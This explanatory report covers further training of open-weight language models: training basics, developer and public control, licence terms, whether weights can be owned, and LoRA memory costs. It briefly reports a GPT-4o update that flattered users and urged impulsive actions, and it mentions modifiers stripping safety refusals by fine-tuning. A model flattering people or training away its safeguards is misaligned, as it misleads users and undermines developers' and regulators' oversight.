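# Further training of open-weight AI models: how easy it is, and who controls the result

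## Open weights, further training and three kinds of control

An AI language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a small amount of code that runs them. The weights determine how the model responds. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so anyone can download a copy, run it without asking, and train it more to change its behavior. Models released this way are called open-weight models. In further training, someone other than the developer trains an open-weight model after its release. Whoever does this is a modifier, and the changed model is a derivative.

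Further training lets a university department or a small company adapt a model it could not afford to build, since a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. It also lets them, or anyone else, remove restrictions that the developer built in. Who controls the model after that depends on licences, hardware and weights, and can't be determined just from the model being called "open".

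### What training does to the weights

A language model passes its input through many layers of simple processing units, and each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of two open-weight models the company released in August 2025 has 116.8 billion weights, in a file of about 65 gigabytes. Training sets these weights. A computer makes a prediction with the current weights, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

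The first and most expensive stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words and word fragments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, estimates that a typical run for a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, equivalent to about 240 years on a single chip. The result of pretraining is a base model. It has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help to predict text, but it only continues the text it is given. If asked "What can I take for a migraine?", it may well continue with three more questions in the style of a web forum.

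Post-training turns the base model into one that responds to prompts. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts paired with good answers and adjusts the weights to make similar answers more probable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a failed ChatGPT update, describes the company's examples as ideal responses written by people or existing models. A developer can use the same method to specialise a model, for instance by continuing to train a general model on a large body of radiological images.

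Some qualities, such as tact, are easier to recognise than to write down. Developers teach these by training on human preferences. People compare or rate the model's answers, and the training rewards outputs that match their judgements. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming, developers can reward correctness without human ratings.

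Reinforcement learning can lead a model to good answers that nobody wrote for it, but also to behaviour that nobody wanted. In April 2025 OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been holding flattery in check. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The base model had not changed, so a fairly small adjustment in post-training was enough to alter how the model treated people.

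Developers also build in most of their safeguards during post-training. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data for its gpt-oss models, then used post-training to teach them to refuse many kinds of harmful request. A modifier uses the same methods as the developer on a smaller scale, starting either from the base model, if the developer published one, or from the post-trained model, which already has the developer's chosen conversational style and refusals.

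Prompting changes the model's input, by adding instructions or documents, and leaves the weights as they were. It can still depend on how the model was trained. For example, a user can shorten the gpt-oss models' reasoning by putting "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, but only because OpenAI trained the models to respond to it. Prompting takes little effort, anyone can reverse it, and it is enough for many purposes. But it draws on what training has already put into the weights, so a user who wants something that is not there has to train the model further.

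### What a developer publishes

With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests to its servers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed, through hosted and programmatic access, to downloadable and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar scale but adds hosted fine-tuning, where customers can have a model trained on their own examples while the company keeps the weights.

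Open-weight models can be downloaded, and journalists and companies often call them "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, along with the materials needed to modify it. These include the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models don't meet this definition because they have restrictive licence conditions and come without training code. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a permissive software licence, Apache 2.0, but they don't meet it either because the company describes their training data only in outline.

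Without the missing parts, a modifier can only adjust a finished model and inherits the developer's earlier decisions. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper that argues for fully open models, points out that an organisation with only the weights can continue training them but cannot rebuild the model with a different mixture of data, change its pretraining objective or try another architecture. If the original developer then stops releasing new versions or tightens the terms, the organisation may reach a "dead end".

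### Control by users, developers and the public

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a family doctor what happened during a patient's stay. Its records are not allowed to leave the building, so it downloads an open-weight model, trains it on several thousand of its past summaries, and installs the derivative on its own machines. Six months later, the developer finds that the original model sometimes reports the wrong dose when a record lists two doses of the same drug. The regulator for medical software decides that nobody should use the model for clinical letters and wants it withdrawn.

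User control is the ability of those who run a model to make it behave as they want, and the hospital has gained a good deal of it. The derivative follows the house style and handles local abbreviations, and patient data stays inside the hospital. The derivative also stays the same from day to day. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that hosted models can change without notice, while an organisation that runs its own copy can keep the same version for as long as it likes and fine-tune it without restriction.

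Developer control is the original developer's ability to keep its limits on the model in force after release. If the hospital had used a hosted model, the developer would have corrected it centrally, and the next morning's letters would have come from the corrected version. As it is, the developer can publish new weights and a warning. Because the hospital's model was built from the flawed original, the hospital has to see the warning, download the new weights, repeat its own training on them and test the result. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, make the general point that such updates work only if downstream users choose to adopt them.

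Limits on what a model may be used for are just as hard to enforce. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b nearly matches its o3 model on HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations, and suggests that open models may matter most in global health, where privacy and cost are constraints. It also says that the gpt-oss models are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but it would have no way of noticing if a hospital trained one to suggest diagnoses anyway.

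Public control is the ability of authorities or other outsiders to monitor, correct or withdraw a model. With a hosted model, the regulator deals with one company. With an open-weight model, it can contact the hospital, which is easy to find and has a reputation to protect, and the hospital will probably comply. But it cannot contact a clinic abroad that took the hospital's derivative from a public repository, merged it with another model and renamed it. Public control therefore remains possible where the user is a regulated body, but weakens as users become harder to find.

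Publishing the weights causes part of this loss, because the developer cannot see how even an unmodified copy is used, and further training adds to it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a safety evaluation applies only to the model the developer tested, not to its derivatives. The developer's test results give the regulator weaker evidence about a model whose weights the hospital has changed than about the original. It is also unsettled who is responsible when a modified model does harm.

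Open weights also help outsiders, because independent researchers can examine the model directly and check the developer's account of it, which they mostly can't do with a hosted model. Tse and colleagues list this scrutiny among the main benefits of openness. They also concede that a hosting company sees little of what its customers do with a model, and that fine-tuning a hosted model can also override its safeguards. The loss of public control is therefore uneven. Outsiders can study an open-weight original better than a hosted model, but they know less about its derivatives and can hardly withdraw the original or the derivatives.

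### Why a release cannot be undone

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI products. OpenAI finished rolling out its flattering GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to soften the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to do anything, but they also could not refuse the change, so anyone who liked the flattering version lost it.

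OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, at more than 3 million a month. They do not allege a comparable flaw in it, but argue that if there had been one, OpenAI could have done nothing about the copies already downloaded. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, it said that determined attackers could retrain them for harm and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access.

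A downloaded model is complete and can run with no further connection to its developer. Toh and Jain list what a hosting developer can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. These measures all work through the developer's servers, so none of them affects a private copy. Toh and Jain want to keep the most capable models off public download, but a developer that publishes open weights also describes release as irreversible. Z.AI, a Chinese company, co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, which notes that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close it again.

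Hugging Face and GitHub can still take a model down, which is a considerable obstacle for casual users but not for someone who finds a copy elsewhere. A developer can also delay publishing the weights, a step that cannot be undone. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in 2026, it first gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, then opened the hosted version more widely, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

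### Permission, means and trainability

Publishing weights does not by itself give the hospital the control described above. Practical control through further training requires permission, means and trainability, and lacking any one can block it. Permission is the legal right, usually under a licence, to train the model and use the resulting model as intended. Means are the computing power, tools, data and skill. Trainability is how much a model gains from a given amount of further training and how much of its existing ability it keeps.

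Solaiman and colleagues make much of the case for treating means as a kind of control. They distinguish whether a model is available from whether it is accessible, and they divide access into resourcing (hardware and cost), technical usability (interfaces, tools, skill and licences) and utility (whether the model works well for the task, for example in the user's language). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was available to anyone who accepted its licence, but in early 2025 running it locally at its original precision and full input length required 12 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $25,000 each.

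Loading the model takes about 810 gigabytes of memory. Full fine-tuning takes 3.25 terabytes, four times as much, because the usual training method stores three extra numbers for every weight. That requires 41 chips, which cost about a million dollars, not including servers. Renting chips lowers the cost, as does LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Solaiman and colleagues write that adapting an open-weight model is possible for those with adequate compute and technical skill. This leaves out the model's trainability. The hospital might have the licence and the chips and still find that its summaries barely improve, or that they improve while the model gets worse at reading laboratory values. If all models of a given size learned equally well, only permission and means would matter.

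Two cases test the definition. In the first, a developer publishes a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B under Apache 2.0. The licence lets the hospital train the model, but the hospital cannot afford to. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who do not modify weights, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams capable of full fine-tuning, and actors with resources like the original developer's. They warn that a strong team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the derivative for ordinary users. A team could also publish a good medical derivative, which the hospital could use if it can pay to run a model that size. The hospital would then have the behaviour that the team chose. The conditions apply to whoever does the training, who also has most of the control.

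A small model might be easy to train on one machine but have a licence that forbids selling the result. The hospital could train it and use it on its own wards. A company that wanted to sell summary software to hospitals could make the model behave exactly as it liked, but could not legally sell the product. Permission therefore has to cover the intended use of the modified model as well as the training. In practice, models that are harder to train often also have more restrictive licences. Alibaba, for example, gave the smaller models in its Qwen2 family permissive terms and put more restrictive ones on larger models.

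A training run fails without enough memory, but someone who ignores the licence can still train the model and sell the result until a court intervenes. Solaiman and colleagues note that customised licences can be difficult to enforce. In practice, a ban on selling restricts the software company, which has customers and a bank account, much more than it restricts an anonymous modifier.

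## What licences allow a modifier to do

The company that wants to sell summary software to hospitals would face very different licence terms depending on which model it started from, though most popular models would impose few restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive licences, which let anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. Of the 500 models, 223 use Apache 2.0 and 63 use MIT. Licences that meet the Open Source Initiative's standard cannot rule out particular uses, so a developer that wants to forbid military applications, or competition with itself, has to write its own terms. Several developers have done this for their largest models.

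### Seven licences compared

The MIT licence grants its permissions on one condition, that the notice stays with every copy. Apache 2.0 adds a patent licence and a duty to mark changed files. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which the Chinese company attached to its Kimi K2 model, keeps the MIT text and adds one sentence about displaying the model's name. For Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, the company wrote a new licence, which appears in full on its *Kimi-K3* page.

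The French company Mistral AI also started from the MIT License. Its *Modified MIT License* (2025) covers Devstral 2, a programming model, and excludes large companies altogether. MiniMax (2026), another Chinese developer, published its M2.7 model under a licence for non-commercial use. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) is a much longer contract and incorporates a separate list of banned uses, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*.

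| Licence | Train it for your own use? | Sell a product built on the derivative? | Publish the derivative? | Offer fine-tuning as a service? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes, with the notices | Yes, with the notices | Yes |
| Kimi K2 (modified MIT) | Yes | Yes, but show "Kimi K2" if the product has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | Yes, with the notices | Yes, with the same display rule |
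| Kimi K3 | Yes, at any size | Yes, with a similar display rule, unless the company's group also runs a large hosting business | Yes, with the notices; large hosts need an agreement for commercial use | Yes, until the group's revenue passes $20 million in 12 months; then only by separate agreement |
| Devstral 2 | Only if the company's revenue is at most $20 million a month | Same limit | Same limit | Same limit |
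| MiniMax M2.7 | Yes, for non-commercial purposes | Only with written authorisation | Yes, for non-commercial purposes | Only with written authorisation, if done for profit |
| Llama 4 | Yes, unless the group had over 700 million monthly users at release; no multimodal models for EU residents or EU-based firms | Yes, within the same limits, showing "Built with Llama" | Yes, within the same limits, under a name that begins with "Llama" | Yes, within the same limits |

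Almost anyone can train any of these models at home, with two exceptions. Meta withholds the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies based there. Both released Llama 4 models are multimodal, so a French hospital could use a product built on Llama 4 but could not train the model itself. The second exception is in Mistral's wording, which removes all rights from "you" if your company or employer takes in more than $20 million a month. Read literally, this would stop a nurse at a large hospital chain from experimenting with Devstral 2 in the evenings. Mistral probably did not intend this, and the clause looks hastily drafted, since it refers to a "restriction in (b)" in a licence that has no (b).

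The same clause covers derivatives, including those made by third parties, so a large company cannot get round it by downloading somebody else's fine-tuned version. It can use the smaller Devstral Small 2, which Mistral released under plain Apache 2.0, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes.

MiniMax defines commercial use as any use primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment, and gives deploying fine-tuned versions as an example. According to *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, on the blog Old Zhang's AI Learning, developers complained that this would stop them using their own copy of M2.7 to write code for a commercial application. A MiniMax employee replied that such use was free, and the company then added a clause permitting personal use, including coding, and use by non-profit organisations for research or education. The licence is less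 clear about a public hospital using the model to write discharge summaries. This use is not primarily commercial, so the general permission seems to cover it. But it is not research or education either, and the added clause mentions modification only for the uses it lists, so a careful hospital would write to MiniMax first.

Under Llama's licence, the modifier rather than Meta owns the derivative. But anyone who passes it on has to include Meta's agreement, and the acceptable-use policy still applies. The policy bans, among other things, military use, malicious code and the unlicensed practice of medicine. It also bans any action to "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", so a modifier who trains away the model's refusals breaks the contract even if nobody uses the result for harm. Meta can then end the agreement, after which the modifier has to delete the model.

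Behavioural rules like these are fairly common. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found that 12.1% of the models on Hugging Face had one of the Responsible AI Licences, the best-known family of licences with such rules.

### Who needs an agreement for Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's new licence explicitly permits fine-tuning, but it treats modifiers differently according to their line of business. It restricts "Model as a Service" businesses, which Moonshot AI defines as those giving a third party access to inference (running the model to get answers) or fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If a licensee or any affiliate runs such a business, and their combined revenue passes $20 million over any consecutive 12 months, the licensee must reach a separate agreement before using the model or its derivatives for any commercial purpose.

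A bank with billions in revenue can train Kimi K3 on its own procedures and let staff ask it questions without needing an agreement, because the licence exempts internal use whatever the size of the user. The exemption applies only if third parties get no access to the model, its outputs or its underlying capabilities. The hospital's discharge summaries go to family doctors, so its use is not strictly internal. But the doctors receive a letter and have no control over the model, so the hospital is not running a Model as a Service business. At most, it has to display "Kimi K3" on the interface, if it is a commercial service with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

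The firm selling summary software is also free to go ahead. The definition excludes end-user products in which the model works only inside specific features, whatever the firm's revenue. The firm could lose this exemption in two ways. If it let customers train the model on their own uploaded records, it would be giving them control over the training data. If a cloud company bought the firm, the buyer would become an affiliate, and its hosting business and revenue would count. The firm would then need an agreement to keep selling the same software.

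A cloud host with revenue above the threshold needs the agreement from the start. The threshold is $20 million in 12 months, counting all of the group's revenue, not just revenue from Kimi K3. That is less than $1.7 million a month, while Mistral's threshold is $20 million a month. The newsletter Interconnected calls the Kimi K3 threshold "comically low" and estimates that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A host can avoid the clause by only relaying requests to models that others run. Renting out bare chips, on which customers install the model themselves, probably falls outside the clause too, because the host is then providing access to hardware, not to a model.

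The restriction on hosts also affects smaller modifiers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes, so most organisations that want their own version would need someone else's servers, and the companies best placed to provide them need Moonshot AI's consent. On the day the weights came out, Willison counted seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Most charged exactly what Moonshot AI charged, which would fit negotiated agreements but doesn't prove that any exist. Old Zhang's AI Learning suggests that developers want such terms because Chinese cloud companies had been selling cheap subscriptions to open-weight models and taking business from the developers that trained them.

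### Can anyone own the weights?

All of this assumes that the licences are legally binding, which is doubtful. A copyright licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, a modifier doesn't need permission and can ignore the licence's conditions.

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably does not protect model weights in the United States. The US Copyright Office protects a work only if a human "actually formed" its expressive elements. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. American law also gives no copyright in a procedure or method of operation, and weights come close to being one.

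Courts protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that no person can read. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. They also argue that a developer could not claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. Most developers do not own that data, and a developer that told a court its model contains the works it was trained on would help the authors and publishers suing it. The software that runs the model is probably protected, but a modifier can often replace it with software written by others.

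Other lawyers are less sure. *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a post on the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's blog, considers whether high-level control of the training process could make someone the author of the weights. It calls this debatable and identifies the functional nature of weights as the harder problem for developers. Its title points to another possible source of protection, since EU law protects some databases because of the investment in them, without requiring creativity. No court has settled the matter, so a modifier who relies on the weights being unprotected is taking a risk.

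The answer also matters for permissive licences. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) assume the opposite, that models are like other software and that courts will enforce open-source conditions through copyright. On that view, a modifier without a valid licence has no right to use the model. If Henderson and Lemley are right, the modifier can use it without one, but a developer that chose an open-source licence to keep derivatives open cannot enforce that condition.

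### Contracts, and people who never agreed to them

A developer could still rely on contract law. Meta's agreement takes effect when someone clicks "I Accept" or, under its own terms, when someone uses or distributes any part of the model. A company that downloads Llama from Meta and breaks the terms has probably broken a contract.

Licence terms are hard to enforce against someone who gets the model from another user because, as Henderson and Lemley write, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." Open-weight licences allow sharing, so the first user commits no breach by passing the model on, and someone who downloads that copy has made no agreement with the developer. Courts have sometimes enforced terms passed on with software, but only where those terms were attached to something the seller could own.

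Even between the original parties, some licence terms may be unenforceable. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, a doctrine called preemption. Henderson and Lemley think bans on competing with the developer are the most vulnerable to preemption, and that non-commercial clauses are vulnerable for similar reasons. Rules against harmful use are more likely to survive, because they protect interests such as privacy and public safety that copyright does not cover. American courts disagree about the test for preemption, and a 2024 ruling about collecting data from the social network X could endanger even these rules.

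If this is right, MiniMax's ban on commercial use is harder to enforce than its ban on exploiting minors. Moonshot AI's hosting clause, which singles out companies that compete with its service, also looks hard to enforce. But Henderson and Lemley expect courts to enforce promises to pay, so a claim against a host that signed an agreement and owes a fee would probably be stronger than a claim against one that never signed.

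When Henderson and Lemley's article appeared in 2025, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms of use, although some had suspended users' accounts. One reason may be that developers collect training data from websites whose own terms forbid it, so a ruling that enforced a developer's terms would strengthen those websites' claims. Henderson and Lemley argue that broad private restrictions deter honest research and competition, and that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to forbid.

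### How the terms get lost

A contract binds only those who agree to it, so it matters whether copies of a model keep the original terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 320,065 pairs of parent model and derivative on Hugging Face and found that the licence label changed in 14.98% of them. Most changes were to looser terms. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires modifiers to pass on the agreement and its list of forbidden uses, but when the label on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such list. Many of the parent models already had permissive licences, so the rate among models with restrictive licences is probably higher than 15%.

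The paper attributes this to pressure towards openness outweighing fear of being sued, but carelessness may be just as important. About 30% of the derivatives' description pages contain wording that marks them as automatically generated, and people who let software write the page may not think hard about the licence field.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) studied whether applications comply with the licences of the models they use. They collected records of 1.6 million models, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the 9,112 most popular, and checked that the code loaded the model. Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) conflicted with the model's licence. Of the applications that used a model with a special machine-learning licence, only 0.4% had a licence of that kind.

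The 35.5% figure is better read as the share of applications that fail to mention the restrictions than as the share that break the law. Two older sets of compatibility rules, applied to the same links, gave rates of 1.1% and 3.2%, largely because they were not designed to handle the use restrictions in machine-learning licences, which the study's own rules require applications to repeat. Many of these applications are also just code that fetches the model by name. Llama's licence requires those who distribute the model or a product that contains it to pass on the agreement, and it's arguable whether this covers a few lines of code that download it. Either way, later users can't learn about the restrictions from the application itself.

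Even the simplest condition, keeping the licence text and copyright notice, often goes unmet. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues checked 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD) and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, and just 5.75% of the applications that used those models kept the notice. By comparison, 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the study had complete licence documentation for their own code, so the practice is common among programmers but has not carried over to models.

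The effect of missing licence terms depends on whether a modifier checks for them. Someone who downloads a Gemma derivative labelled "Apache 2.0" without checking further has agreed to no other terms, and on Henderson and Lemley's analysis Google would have no contract claim against them. A company whose lawyers check the model's ancestry will find the Gemma terms and may decide not to use the model.

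### Firms with lawyers, and people who intend harm

Licence terms can change what companies do even when it is doubtful that a court would enforce them. Ollama, which distributes software for running models, offered M2.7 as a cloud service only after obtaining a commercial licence, according to Old Zhang's AI Learning. Willison said in April 2025 that Llama's terms had become a liability now that it had good rivals, because they were "just limiting enough" to send a user elsewhere. A company deciding whether to comply compares the cost of an agreement with that of a lawsuit, worried customers or a failed sale of the business, and it may well sign even if its lawyers expect to win. Companies in the EU have another reason to care about the licence, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source models depends on it.

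Publicity helps enforce licence terms where courts have not, because companies with a brand to protect have reason to avoid stories about violations. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched an AI model built on DeepSeek V3, and Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that it had deleted DeepSeek's MIT licence file. Rakuten only had to leave that text file in place, and all it could gain by removing it was the appearance of having built the model alone. Cursor faced a similar dispute the same month for using Kimi K2.5 without credit.

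Licence terms do not deter someone who does not care about being sued or named. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence, which they called ChatBIT. Meta correctly replied that any such use was unauthorised and broke its acceptable-use policy, but the researchers had the weights, and Meta had no realistic way to take them back or to bring a case that would matter to them. Licence terms are equally ineffective against a criminal who, under a false name, trains a model to write fraudulent messages.

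American copyright law does not give developers a substitute for licence restrictions. It forbids breaking technical locks on protected works, and a developer might argue that a model's trained refusals are such a lock. But the Copyright Office has taken the view that bypassing a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning, is not circumvention under that law.

The clause against removing safety measures may restrict the wrong people. A university researcher who wants to measure how easily training removes Llama's refusals has to break the clause to do so, and the university's legal department may object. Someone who removes the refusals because they want to use the modified model doesn't face that obstacle.

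Authorities that have acted against harmful derivatives have been able to use other laws. Henderson and Lemley cite a lawsuit that the People of California brought in August 2024 over modified open-source image generators that produced sexual images of people without their consent. The claim rests on the state's unfair business practices statute and would be the same whatever licence the original models carried.

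## Tools, computing power and skill

Someone who ignores a licence still needs a computer that can load and train the model. A gaming PC is enough for a model with a few billion weights. The largest open-weight models need chips worth several hundred thousand dollars, or an account with a company that rents them out. Most people who modify models keep costs down by using LoRA and storing the weights at lower precision.

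### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. The model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, and each matrix turns one list into another. For example, a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning would adjust all of them.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing W and training two thin matrices beside it. Matrix A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and matrix B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a table of the same shape as W, and the model then uses the sum of the two:

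W′ = W + BA

In practice, a constant scales BA up or down. A and B hold 65,536 numbers each, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16,777,216, about 0.8% as many. The modifier chooses the "rank", which is 16 here.

An incoming list of 4,096 numbers passes through W as before. It also passes through A, which reduces it to 16 numbers, and then through B, which expands those back to 4,096. The model adds the two results. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so at first the model behaves exactly like the original. However long training lasts, the change to W can combine only 16 patterns, because everything A passes to B has to fit into 16 numbers. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task requires only a few such patterns, and found that one or two could be enough on GPT-3.

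The frozen weights still take up memory, but only A and B need the three extra numbers that ordinary training stores for each weight. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, about the size of the model itself. The trained add-on, or adapter, was 35 megabytes, small enough to email to anyone who already has the original model. The modifier can also add BA to W permanently, so that the derivative runs as fast as the original.

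### Storing the weights at lower precision

With LoRA, the model's own weights become the main use of memory. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a model with 8 billion weights fills 16 gigabytes. Software can round each weight to 4 bits, which allows 16 possible values, and store a shared scale for each small group of weights. The model then takes up a little over 4 gigabytes and usually loses a little accuracy.

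Rounded weights are hard to train directly because a single training step moves a weight by far less than the gap between two neighbouring values, so rounding would erase the change. LoRA avoids this by keeping W frozen at 4 bits while training A and B, which are tiny, at full precision. This combination, called QLoRA, lets people train fairly large models on one graphics card.

Some developers now do the rounding themselves. *Kimi K2 Thinking Outperforms Proprietary Models with New Techniques* describes how Moonshot AI simulated 4-bit arithmetic while fine-tuning Kimi K2 Thinking, so that the model would work well once rounded. The model's file is 594 gigabytes, compared with about a terabyte for the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct. The smaller file helps people who only want to run the model, but anyone who wants to train all of the weights has to expand them first, which does not restore the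 detail lost in rounding.

### What LoRA can fail to teach

Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3 and several smaller models. Later comparisons are less favorable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews several, including one that found LoRA 1.96 points behind on average across more than 100 language tasks. Another found that earlier reports of equal performance had often used the same data to pick the best version of a model and to score it. With that corrected, LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples, a gap few users would notice.

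The case for LoRA comes mainly from Thinking Machines, an American AI company that sells LoRA training and so has a financial interest in it. Its paper *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, reports experiments with ranks from 1 to 512, trying many learning rates for each. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the numbers. LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples but fell behind on large ones, which exceeded the adapter's capacity. It also did clearly worse when the company applied it only to the model's attention matrices, which relate words to each other, and left out the layers that process each word afterwards.

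Even a rank-1 adapter was enough for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines attributes this to the small amount of information in the feedback. When answers are only marked right or wrong, each one supplies about one bit, so 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million numbers in which to store them.

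In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap on a different kind of task. They drew up customer service flowcharts, with 14 steps for booking travel and 55 for handling an insurance claim, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write thousands of conversations that followed them. They trained small Qwen models on these conversations without showing the models the flowcharts. Claude then played the customer in 200 test conversations per model and graded each conversation from 1 to 5.

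On travel booking, full fine-tuning scored 4.11 for carrying out the task correctly. LoRA scored between 2.10 and 2.54, with the highest rank, 128, scoring lowest. The LoRA models still finished more than 95% of conversations, but often by skipping decisions or ending too early. On insurance claims, full fine-tuning scored 4.47 and LoRA at rank 128 scored 2.10. The gap was small on technical support for Zoom, where full fine-tuning scored 4.50 and LoRA 4.14. That task had about twice as much training data as the insurance task. When Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the conversations instead, the order stayed the same but the gaps shrank.

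A too-small adapter probably doesn't explain this. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* recommends, as a very rough guide, at least as many trainable numbers as there are tokens (words or word fragments) in the answers being learned. At rank 16 the travel model had 13 million trainable numbers for 1,912 conversations, or about 6,800 for each, and a chat about a holiday is unlikely to contain that many tokens.

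A better explanation may be the difference in what the two groups measured. For learning from examples, Thinking Machines compared how well the models predicted the next token. Dennis and colleagues measured this too, and found that models trained with LoRA at rank 32 predicted unseen conversations slightly better than fully fine-tuned ones but followed the procedure much worse. So LoRA can equal full training on prediction and still teach less of the behaviour the modifier wanted.

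Dennis and colleagues go further and argue that procedures can't fit into a low-rank change at all. They compared the weights before and after full fine-tuning and calculated that a change of rank 128 could reproduce at most 43% to 51% of the difference. But this describes only the solution that full fine-tuning found, and there may be one of lower rank. They also tried only one learning rate for LoRA, ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. That was a sensible choice, since Thinking Machines advises it, but *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) argues that plain LoRA may be good enough once the learning rate is properly tuned.

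LoRA is probably fine for the hospital's discharge summaries, since the model already knows how to summarise and mainly has to learn a house style and some abbreviations. If the hospital wanted the model to take a patient through a triage procedure with dozens of branches, it should budget for full fine-tuning of a smaller model, or at least test that against LoRA. It should also be careful about training the same adapter repeatedly. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* attributes most of the forgetting under LoRA to a few new directions that LoRA adds to the weights, and warns that these would build up over repeated rounds.

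### A trillion weights

Many of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models. They divide much of the network into separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few for each token. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for any one token, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2*. This saves a great deal of arithmetic but no memory, because all the experts have to be loaded in case the next token uses different ones.

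For further training, the memory matters more. The usual method of full fine-tuning takes about eight bytes per weight, or 22.4 terabytes for Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights. That would fill 280 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $7 million, not counting the servers and the network to connect them. LoRA needs little more memory than the 1.56 terabytes that the published weights take up. A standard server with eight H200 chips, at 141 gigabytes per chip, can't hold that much, so the modifier needs at least two such servers and has to coordinate training between them.

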